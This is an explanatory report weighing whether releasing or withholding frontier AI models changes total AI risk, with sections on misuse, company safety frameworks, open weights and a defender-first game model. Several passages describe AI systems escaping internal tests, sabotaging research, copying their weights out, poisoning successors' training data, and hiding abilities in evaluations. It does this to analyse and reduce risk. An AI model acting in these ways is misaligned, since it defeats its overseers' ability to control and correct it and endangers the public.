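# Whether releasing or withholding a frontier AI model changes overall AI risk

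## What it means to release or withhold a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A company that has trained one can release it, making it available to anyone who signs up or pays, or withhold it from the public, whether or not the company keeps using it. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much this choice changes the total risk from AI, and about whether it matters as much as the earlier decision to train the model.

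A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. When a company withholds a model, it keeps this file on its servers and gives the public no access. Fraudsters cannot sign up to use the model, but neither can hospitals or volunteers who maintain widely used software. The company's engineers can still use it on anything from customer emails to the code for the next model, and anyone who steals the file has the complete model. The dispute is over how much safer, if at all, withholding the model makes everyone else.

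### A model's life, stage by stage

Training comes first. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe an initial run of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, followed by further training that refines the raw model for its intended uses. Only the developer's own staff can use the model at this point, but training is already hard to undo. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models from outside the companies, explains why in a footnote. If a company stops using a model or takes it off the market, the risks from that use stop too, but the weights remain after training ends and somebody can steal them. Deleting every copy would remove the risk of theft, but a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has little reason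 to do so. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

Testing gives slightly more people access to the model. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute, check it for dangerous abilities, and the company can end the outsiders' access when they finish. When METR reviewed the practice in January 2025, many company safety policies concentrated their checks at this stage, before public release. METR objected that if employees are already using the model, these tests come too late to prevent problems inside the company.

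Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company that made it, for research, coding or other work. The users are employees, sometimes only one team, and the AI agents they run. The company can stop using the model at any time, but what it produced remains, including any successor that the withheld model helped build. Outsiders often know little about this stage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, partly addresses this. It commits Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks, from misaligned behaviour or automated research, well beyond those the company has already analysed in public.

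In a limited release, a company gives only selected outside organisations access to a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The company can revoke their access, but it cannot take back what they have already made or learned with the model.

In a hosted public release, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model, but it runs on servers that the developer controls. The developer can therefore filter requests, ban accounts, fix faults and withdraw the model. Withdrawal ends new use, but a rival that has already collected the model's outputs can still train another model on them to copy its abilities, which is called distillation. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems.

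Publishing a model's weights is the last step in opening it up, and nobody can recall them. Anyone can download the weights, run them privately, alter them and train away the safeguards. Hosting sites can remove their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find another copy. The developer also cannot force anyone to install a corrected version.

Many companies use staged release. They widen access in steps, by model size, user group or function, so that they can find faults while few people are exposed to them.

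Training a model and openly releasing its weights are the hardest steps to reverse, while a company can largely switch off the forms of access in between. A withheld model may go unused, or it may write most of the company's code. The second case widens the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the best model used inside a company and the best one the public can use.

### Four kinds of risk

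*Misuse* is harm done by people who use a model for bad ends, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. It depends on release more than the other three risks do, because outsiders need access to a model to misuse it. But outsiders can also gain access by theft, and employees already have it. METR lists misuse by a company's own staff, for ideological or practical reasons, among the dangers of an unreleased model.

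*Loss of control* is harm done by an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend and cannot correct. It can happen without a release, since an AI agent inside a company could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or recruit human supporters, and METR adds that such behaviour could begin during training. Release can still affect this risk. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay on the AI Futures notes blog, a system would need greater capability to seize power from inside a company than it would once the public was using it everywhere.

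*Concentration of power* means that a company, a government or a small group gains lasting dominance over everyone else by controlling advanced AI. This could also happen without a release, for example through exclusive use of a strong model.

*Faster racing* means that developers speed up, and take fewer precautions, in response to one another. Release can contribute to this directly, since rivals can use a public model in their own research or distil it. The same essay calls this acceleration plausibly the biggest drawback of public release. But even without a release, news or rumours of a strong internal model may be enough to make competitors hurry.

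None of the four strictly requires a public release. Misuse by outsiders comes closest, but outsiders could also steal the model.

### Three views

One view is that withholding a model lowers overall risk, because it keeps dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them and gives defenders and safety researchers time to prepare. Even METR, whose essay is mostly about the dangers before release, agrees that checks at release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime through a company's service and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons.

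Others hold that *withholding changes little*. Some of them think the serious danger comes from training and internal use, which continue whether or not the model is released. Some think that rivals soon offer a substitute, meaning another model, or a stolen or imitated copy, that gives the same person the same capability for the same purpose.

The remaining view is that *withholding raises risk*, because a wide gap between the models a company uses internally and those it releases leaves society unprepared for what is coming and puts the strongest systems in very few hands. *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use, though its author is far from confident about this.

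### An accounting

These views differ over quantities, and a simple piece of bookkeeping makes the quantities explicit. Take as the total the expected harm from AI, over some chosen period, in a world where the company releases its model. Let *s* be the share of that total that depends on release. Let *c* be the fraction of that share which withholding removes, and let *g* be the risk that withholding adds elsewhere, again as a share of the total. Then:

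**Net reduction in total risk = s × c − g**

A negative result means that withholding has raised the total.

The same decision to withhold a model can lower or raise total risk, as two invented cases show. Suppose s = 0.4, c = 0.25 and g = 0.05. Withholding removes a quarter of the 40% that depends on release, which is 10% of the total, and adds 5% elsewhere, so total risk falls by 5%. Now suppose s = 0.1, with c and g as before. Withholding removes only 2.5% of the total and still adds 5%, so total risk rises by 2.5%. With these values of c and g, withholding leaves total risk unchanged when s = 0.2.

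For a single model among many, s and g may both be tiny fractions of all AI risk. The sign of the change in risk still depends on whether s × c is larger than g.

The value of c falls when substitutes exist, when someone steals the weights or when the delay is short. Even permanent, leak-proof withholding with no side effects cannot cut total risk by more than s. Not training the model would also remove the risk from internal use and from theft of the weights, minus any risk a rival's model would create in its place.

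Withholding a model lowers overall risk only if s × c is greater than g, where s is the share of risk that depends on release, c is the fraction of that share that withholding removes, and g is the risk that withholding adds. Withholding might change little because s is small, if the danger starts inside the company, or because c is small, if others catch up. These claims need separate evidence, and both also require g to be small. If g is greater than s × c, withholding raises risk. This can happen even when most risk depends on release, if withholding removes little of it.

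The formula adds harms that occur at different times, and the answer may depend on how far ahead one looks. *Beware delaying public deployment* rates the effect of delay on misuse alone as good in the near term, unclear in the medium term and likely, though not conclusively, bad in the long term. An estimate of s, c or g therefore needs a stated time period.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

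Companies already reason about something close to c when they assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what would exist without it. The result depends on what they compare the model with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, lists several baselines in use: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. If a model gives a novice far more help with a dangerous task than a search engine would, it adds a great deal of risk compared with the tools of 2023, but it may seem to add almost none compared with an equally capable rival product from last month.

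Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure and easier to estimate than absolute risk, but they worry about measuring it relative to competitors. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, at least six referred to marginal risk relative to competitors, some only by implication.

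| Company and framework date | What the company compares its model with | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A developer that passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, and would then press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's high-risk model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI could adjust its safeguards, under conditions |
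| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models of similar capability with weaker security | Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security levels |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model | The "critical" threshold applies only if the threat scenario would not otherwise occur |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weights models | Microsoft considers the added uplift when it rates the risk |
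| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, which might include other models | The thresholds concern material uplift beyond these |

Uplift, in the last two rows, is how much access to a model improves a person's success at a harmful task.

The clauses mostly concern the strength of safeguards, but the same reasoning applies to withholding, because if the capability is already available, holding back one more copy achieves little. OpenAI attached the most explicit conditions. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires the company to confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. In May 2026, the company still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

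Anthropic has since rewritten its policy around the same problem. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, but with exceptions for what competitors did. According to Williams and colleagues, the 2023 original allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and the October 2024 update added the broader clause shown in the table. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason was that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports another motive. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could bring heavy burdens or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Under the July 2026 version,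 if Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal argument to proceed, it must also set out how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

Such comparisons are difficult because a company has to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, often with little more than the rival's own publications. Even if a comparable, less protected model exists, that alone does not make c zero. Williams and colleagues say c would be zero for misuse only if bad actors knew about the other model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using the two together. They rate the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely.

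For harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, a second poorly protected model adds risk because more people end up using one. The argument that a second model adds little risk is even weaker for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second could roughly double that chance, before counting any interaction between them.

Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Suppose ten releases in a row each raise total risk by 3% over the previous level. Every developer can truthfully call its own step small, yet total risk ends up about 34% higher. That rise is visible against a baseline fixed at an earlier date, but not against one that moves with the latest competitor.

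## Arguments about where the risk arises

Comparing one public model with the next makes most sense if the danger begins when outsiders get access. METR disputed that premise in its January 2025 essay, and writers have since disagreed about whether training, internal use or release deserves the most worry.

### Harm before release

METR considers AI more comparable to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology than to ordinary products. Manufacturers crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards and run clinical trials before selling their products, because customers face the most risk. A check just before release would suit AI too if most of the harm came from malicious users or mass adoption. But developers of dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology must take strong security measures long before anyone uses them, because merely possessing them can endanger other people.

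METR argues that an AI model can be dangerous before its release because it can be stolen, staff can misuse it, and AI agents can pursue aims that nobody gave them. Withholding a model therefore does not make it safe, and testing it just before release is too late to prevent an earlier theft. METR wants companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test it before wide internal use, secure its weights, and monitor their own staff and agents.

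Eighteen months earlier, Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) had reached the opposite conclusion. Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued that a model is only a mathematical function and cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it. He concluded that developing a model cannot be harmful, and that governments should regulate dangerous uses rather than development. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay, which predicts that people shut out of the best models will get them through blackmail, bribery and theft. His argument also fits the chatbots of 2023 better than today's agents, which companies run with tools during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that models in an internal test had broken out and attacked another company, as the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts.

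Even testing a model before internal use may miss concerning behaviour. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview before letting staff use it widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour appeared only after that review, during monitored internal use.

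METR's essay establishes that some risk exists before release but does not estimate how much. The best reply is that far fewer people have access to a model before release than after. A company has thousands of employees at most, whom it can screen and watch, while a popular service has many millions of users. Nearly everyone who would use a model for fraud is outside the company, so *s*, the share of risk that depends on release, must be close to 1 for fraud. METR does not deny this, and still considers testing before release necessary. It also concedes that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against thieves, which slightly favours withholding.

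METR's claim that training is harder to reverse than deployment holds for a hosted model but not for open weights, because a company can delete a model it has kept to itself but not the copies that others have downloaded.

### The model that builds its successor

METR worries about what a model might do inside the company. *Beware delaying public deployment* is more concerned with what the model might build there. Its author reasons roughly as follows:

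1. A company lets a model do AI research on its own, and the model develops a more capable successor.
2. The model that does this work determines the successor's aims. If its own aims are bad, or serve only a few people, the successor's probably will be too.
3. Once a successor could seize power if widely used, people will probably fail to keep it out of wide use.
4. So the time to intervene is before the company hands its research to the first model. A safety check at the successor's public release comes too late.

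One argument is that people might be unable to hold such a system back. It might appear safe in tests, or outmanoeuvre the people trying to restrain it. Competition and the system's usefulness would push the company to deploy it anyway. Even if the company didn't deploy it, the system might escape, or someone might steal and deploy it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the same group published in 2025, illustrates the timing. In the story, an AI called Agent-4 automates research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5, to which company and government leaders defer by December. Humanity dies in 2030, but the last real chance to prevent this comes before the end of 2027. The story clarifies the argument but, because it is fiction, is not evidence for any of the premises.

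At least one developer takes the link between model generations seriously. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview examines several routes to harm, including a model poisoning the training data of future models or undermining safety research. Including these routes does not mean they are likely. The argument is also much weaker while humans still direct the research. If people choose the training data and inspect the results, they partly determine the successor's aims, and a check before release might still catch a fault in time.

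Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that delaying release does little to prevent a takeover. The essay argues separately that delay does harm by widening the gap between a company's internal models and its public ones. A wide gap, it says, leaves society unprepared, concentrates power, and leaves outside researchers studying out-of-date systems. According to the essay, a limited release to selected partners loses most of the benefits of public access. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, it recommends reversing the usual order, so that the public gets a model before the company uses it for that research.

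The author concedes that delay probably reduces near-term misuse, and that one could keep public models permanently well behind the best ones so that defenders always had the advantage. That would be expensive and take discipline, and if the public ever caught up in one jump, society might be less prepared than if progress had been gradual. The author also guesses that the benefits of release outweigh the help it gives to rivals, but offers no calculation.

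The argument's weakest point is that release also helps rivals. Suppose prompt release shrinks the internal-public gap from six months to one, but helps rivals so much that dangerous systems arrive eight months sooner. The public then learns five months earlier what insiders know, but has eight months less to prepare. Whether release helps society prepare therefore depends on how much it speeds up other developers.

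The author accepts that delaying release may be a good step towards delaying internal use or development, even if its direct effect is harmful. A government that has learned to delay releases might find it easier to slow training, but it might also go no further than delaying releases. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before they release a frontier model. The author fears that rules like this could hold back public access while internal use continues.

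### Secrecy and concentrated power

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, starts from the expectation that companies will deploy the most advanced future systems internally first. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, is about who would be in charge during this internal deployment. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

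Kokotajlo guessed that frontier abilities were typically announced three to nine months after they first existed. He expects leaders to keep AGI secret for longer, because they will fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a shutdown ordered by the government. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to heed. Humanity could lose control of the system if they wrongly concluded that it shared their aims. Even a system that did share their aims could help them take over the government.

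He used to think openness was dangerous because it would start a race that the least careful developer would win. He now believes that the race is happening anyway and that secrecy mostly keeps information from people who should have it. For example, the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress, while the Soviet Union found out about it.

The comparison works better for states than for companies. A foreign intelligence service may well learn what an American laboratory has built, but a smaller American competitor probably lacks spies that good. That competitor could learn something new from an announcement and get real help from a public model.

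Kokotajlo's remedies also suggest that a company could withhold a model from the public with less risk of concentrating power. He would have companies publish the test scores of their best internal models, along with a safety case, a written argument for why the system is not endangering the public. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use. He would not publish the weights, since terrorists could download them too. If he is right, much of the danger of a wide gap comes from secrecy, which a company can end without a public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* is less hopeful about this approach, arguing that wide use reveals a model's abilities better than selected testers would.

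### Whether to build it at all

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also fear concentrated power. They estimate that, on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, a system substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They propose that nobody build one until it is safe to do so.

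Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in a 2025 book that the dangerous act is building superhuman AI, whoever is allowed to use it afterwards. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the book's central claim that if people build such a system, the default outcome is that they lose control of it. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that training shapes an AI's behaviour without letting engineers choose its goals directly. They also argue that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could defeat any attempt to correct it, and that humanity would not get a second try.

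Scher and colleagues at MIRI therefore propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits training by the number of arithmetic operations in a run. The coalition would ban runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train its R1 model, so a new run of that size would be illegal. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

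The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could train it without approval.

Timing matters as much here as in the two-step argument. Scher and colleagues insist on stopping before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, or can automate AI research, inspectors must control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires more intrusive checks.

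Yet the same proposal would preserve access to existing models. Someone can believe that superintelligence would kill everyone without objecting to the public using today's chatbots. If the premise holds only for much stronger systems, it gives little guidance on whether to release current ones. That decision would depend on misuse and indirect effects. Sales and rivals' research could speed up the development of dangerous systems, while first-hand experience of AI could make voters more willing to stop them. Scher and colleagues think the political will for a halt would exist if people, including world leaders, understood the risk. A company that withheld a system above the dangerous level from the public would still be running it.

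No one knows where that level lies. Scher and colleagues set their limits low because, they say, the field cannot reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. This uncertainty also makes the division between safe existing models and dangerous future ones provisional, since new models join the existing ones every year.

A review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The third question is the most relevant to release. If weaker systems cause visible but survivable trouble first, society may learn from them, and it can learn more from systems it can see. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction is far too high to accept.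 That is a reason to act despite uncertainty, but the agreement they propose depends on many governments acting together. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

### The case for withholding

People who favour withholding can accept much of this and still point to a more immediate danger. Suppose a model enables someone to make a pathogen they could not otherwise have made. The first clear evidence might be an outbreak, and by then withdrawing the model would be too late to help. Regulators often let products onto the market and tighten the rules after early accidents, but that approach works badly when the first accident could kill millions.

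The argument is strongest for open weights, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. A developer can cut off access to a hosted model, although harm already done may be permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, accepts that open weights widen access and make new research possible, but warns that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks.

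The argument also assumes that attackers would otherwise gain more from a release than defenders would. Scher and colleagues expect this to be true for a time even where defence eventually wins. It may one day be possible to secure all critical software, but before then AI will probably be able to attack systems that nobody has yet repaired. Anthropic gave a similar reason for limiting Mythos Preview to selected partners. According to *The Deferral Trap*, it wanted defenders to get ahead before less responsible actors had equivalent abilities. A period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does is called a defender-first window. In biology, the delay between attack and defence could be worse. The Center for AI Safety notes that even if AI helped to develop a vaccine, many people would die waiting for it.

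The main objection to precaution is that almost any powerful technology could conceivably cause a catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) therefore argues for permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only when there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders whether or not a model is public. The essay adds that even the best models of August 2025 gave bad actors only negligible advantages.

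That last claim needs new evidence for each generation of models. According to the Center for AI Safety, a 2026 review by the biosecurity group SecureBio judged the catastrophic risk substantially enabled by Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible" for known types of chemical and biological weapons, and low, with substantial uncertainty, for novel ones.

Neither side can settle the argument by placing the burden of proof on the other. Waiting for proof that release is dangerous could mean waiting until a pandemic happens. Forbidding anything that might conceivably lead to a pandemic would also mean forbidding training and internal use, because stolen weights cannot be recovered. Withholding is easiest to defend as a delay that gives defenders time to repair software or screen DNA orders. If nobody uses that time, defenders will be no better prepared when the delay ends.

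### Pandemics against takeover

The case for withholding needs an estimate of how many lives are at stake. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, provides one in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He considers models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He compares a world in which companies publish the weights of such models with one in which nobody does and hosted models have good safeguards.

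Greenblatt estimates that publication would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, though most years would bring no pandemic and a few might bring a terrible one. He puts the COVID-19 death toll at around 30 million and thinks publication would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. He considers the estimate very uncertain. It depends heavily on how many moderately competent terrorists there are and whether one well-publicised attack would inspire others.

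At $1 million to $10 million per death, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that open weights add that much to the economy beyond what hosted models would. If no other effects mattered, he would consider publishing the weights harmful.

He still thinks that its benefits probably outweigh the deaths, because he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. Open models help safety research because outside researchers can alter them, remove their refusals and study their internal workings. Public access also makes society more aware of what AI can do. If the release in the earlier formula is publication of the weights, he believes that *g*, the risk that withholding adds, is larger than *s* × *c*, the risk that it removes.

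Greenblatt expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people, counting takeover and other causes. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. The 100,000 expected deaths from a year of publication are about 0.006% of that total, so publication would save lives on balance if it reduced expected deaths from AI by more than that fraction. If it increased them by the same fraction, the expected deaths from publication would double. Greenblatt does not calculate the reduction, and says that it depends on difficult questions about the value of additional safety research and public awareness. For anyone who accepts his 30% estimate, the main question is whether open weights make takeover slightly more or slightly less likely, which nobody has measured.

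One reader of the post had found little sign that safety researchers used DeepSeek's largest open models; they mostly worked with much smaller ones. Since small models become dangerous later than large ones, companies could publish the small ones and keep most of the benefit for research. Another reader suggested that a country such as North Korea, which probably could not train a frontier model itself, could adapt an open one for many harmful purposes. A third feared that a dangerous model might hide its abilities in tests, leading a company to publish it by mistake.

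Greenblatt's conclusion applies only to models within a certain range of ability. He thinks open weights will probably be harmful once models can copy themselves and survive without human help, or can speed up AI research significantly, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. He also thinks the benefits of open weights would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, as Kokotajlo proposes.

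He does not campaign for publication either, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He would regard it as an aggressive act by the company unless an impartial and legitimate third party made the decision. His advice is mostly for people who worry about takeover, whom he urges not to use their political influence to fight open weights at this level. He would still press companies to filter virology out of the training data, which might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. He would also press them to lobby for better screening of DNA orders, which he thinks could remove most of the risk.

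### Openness as a defence

Howard's larger argument for open models is that restricting them concentrates power. He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model that is impossible to misuse, just as nobody can make a general-purpose computer that is. Regulators who insist on safety must therefore limit the public to a narrow service while the company keeps the full model. Its staff can alter that model, study it and use it to build better ones, so their lead grows. Outsiders who want the same power will steal the weights, train their own model for what was then about $100 million, or work their way into the companies or government departments in charge. Howard concludes that restrictions would leave the strongest technology with the richest and least scrupulous groups. He would rather give it to everyone, because he expects most people to use it to create and to protect.

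In July 2023, Howard argued against a proposal to license frontier models. He believed there was plenty of time, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. By late 2025, Scher and colleagues were citing independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. If those experts are closer to right, the insiders' lead could become decisive much sooner than Howard assumed, and the danger from anyone else with the same model could also come much sooner.

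In a June 2026 thread that Willison (2026) quoted, Howard argued that a company that has the best model and believes AI should slow down should not use that model for frontier research, but that everyone else should have access to it. He said this would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power and that, by definition, the frontier would not advance. The second claim is doubtful, because a rival with access could use the model to build a better one. Howard does not want to slow AI self-improvement. He wants to open it up to everyone, and he objects that Anthropic uses its best model for such research while hindering others who try.

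Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that a company that controls access to the frontier can come to see itself as the technology's governor. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, object to a company deciding alone to release a dangerous model or to restrict society's choices about its own security. Their objection is to unaccountable decisions, so a public body could address it while still keeping a model from general release.

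A broad industry coalition now defends open weights too, though more cautiously than Howard. Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeals to the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. It also argues that closed models are not inherently safe because they too can be breached or misused. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies had signed the letter by August. Google and OpenAI signed despite selling mostly closed models, while Anthropic had not signed when Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) appeared on 27 July. The letter envisages specialised, cheaper open models for most work, with frontier-scale systems reserved for the hardest problems. It does not ask companies to open every model, so its position is compatible with withholding the weights of the strongest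 ones.

AI Frontiers goes further and argues that frontier models should also be open, because otherwise workers and public agencies will have to rent essential tools from a handful of companies. It notes that developers have shared more than 140,000 adapted versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Those numbers show that open models can be useful, but not that most of these uses require frontier models.

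Two things limit how far openness can spread power or protect people. Anyone can download an open model, but running it at scale takes many chips, so a company with vast data centres might keep most of its advantage even if everyone had the same weights. Howard's faith in the well-meaning majority also matters less where one attacker is enough to cause the harm. Thousands of programmers can repair a flaw in shared software before most criminals exploit it, but a virus can't be recalled after its release, however many biologists want to help.

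### The facts in dispute

Each argument depends on a claim about the world that its author has not established.

| Argument | The factual premise it needs |
|---|---|
| Harm before release | Theft, misuse by staff and unintended behaviour inside companies make up a large part of total risk |
| The model that builds its successor | AI will do research with so little human direction that it determines its successors' aims |
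| The internal-public gap | Public access prepares society faster than it helps rivals build dangerous systems |
| Secrecy and concentrated power | A few insiders can hide a decisive lead for long enough to use it |
| Do not build it | Nobody can control superhuman AI built with anything like present methods |
| Withholding against catastrophic misuse | The model gives attackers uplift they cannot get elsewhere, and defences improve during the delay |
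| Greenblatt's weighing | Open weights reduce takeover risk through research and awareness by more than they increase it by spreading capabilities |
| Openness as a defence | Wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and gives real power to people without large data centres |

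## Mathematical models of who a delay holds back

Whether a delay gives defenders an advantage depends on how fast each side works and on whether attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. Two preprints from 2026 model these questions mathematically. One finds that defenders should nearly always get a new model first, while the other finds that the answer depends on several quantities nobody has measured. They differ mainly because the first assumes attackers can't get the capability elsewhere during the delay.

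### Older theory about software flaws

Both preprints build on a debate in computer security. Someone who discovers a flaw in a program can tell the public at once or first give the vendor time to write a patch. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a public-interest body that sets the length of this protected period and a vendor that decides when to release the patch. The vendor typically releases it later than is best for society, so the body does better by shortening the period to hurry the vendor. The industry norm became 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Such secrecy helps only while attackers have not found the flaw. In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Canann (2019) concluded that disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can search for unknown flaws with few resources.

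Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether this reasoning carries over to AI research. They thought the answer depended partly on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders could use it to develop and spread a fix. Programmers can often write a software patch within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. AI misuse more often exploits social behavior, which can be harder to fix. For example, criminals have imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and there is no easy way to patch people's trust in a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and would do so more often than publication in computer security.

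### A race between patch and exploit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a protected period to an AI model that can find software flaws. It describes a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The players are a developer, a defender who maintains software, and an attacker. The developer moves first by choosing a window, which is the number of rounds the defender has the model before the attacker gets it. If the window is zero, both get the model at once. Under an embargo, neither gets it.

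The defender and the attacker then race over one or more flaws in the same software. The game lasts 48 rounds, each representing a week. In each round a player attempts one step, and the chance of success depends on which AI model that player has. The attacker must find the flaw and write a working exploit, and can then attack in every remaining round. The defender must find the flaw and write, test and ship a patch. Users then take another nine weeks to install it everywhere, a figure based on industry data on how long software companies take to fix flaws. Shipping the patch also gives the attacker a shortcut, because comparing the old and new versions of the program can reveal the flaw.

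A strike does less damage as more users install the patch. Landolt and colleagues work out both players' best moves in every possible situation in the last round, then work backward through the earlier rounds in the same way. This gives the expected damage for any window. The defender's welfare is minus that damage, minus a penalty for the defender's own work. The developer chooses the window with the highest welfare after subtracting a penalty for each week of delay.

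Simple arithmetic shows why equal access favours the attacker. A player with a one-in-four chance of completing a step each week takes four weeks on average, so adding the averages for all the steps gives each side's average total time. The table gives these totals for one flaw, using the paper's success rates for Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, but leaves out the attacker's shortcut.

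| Policy | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release: both use Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Embargo: both use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Defender-first window: only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

The better model speeds up both sides, but the defender has more steps to complete, and the model does not shorten the nine weeks of installation. An embargo gives the defender no head start because it leaves both sides with the old model, and only the window puts the defender ahead.

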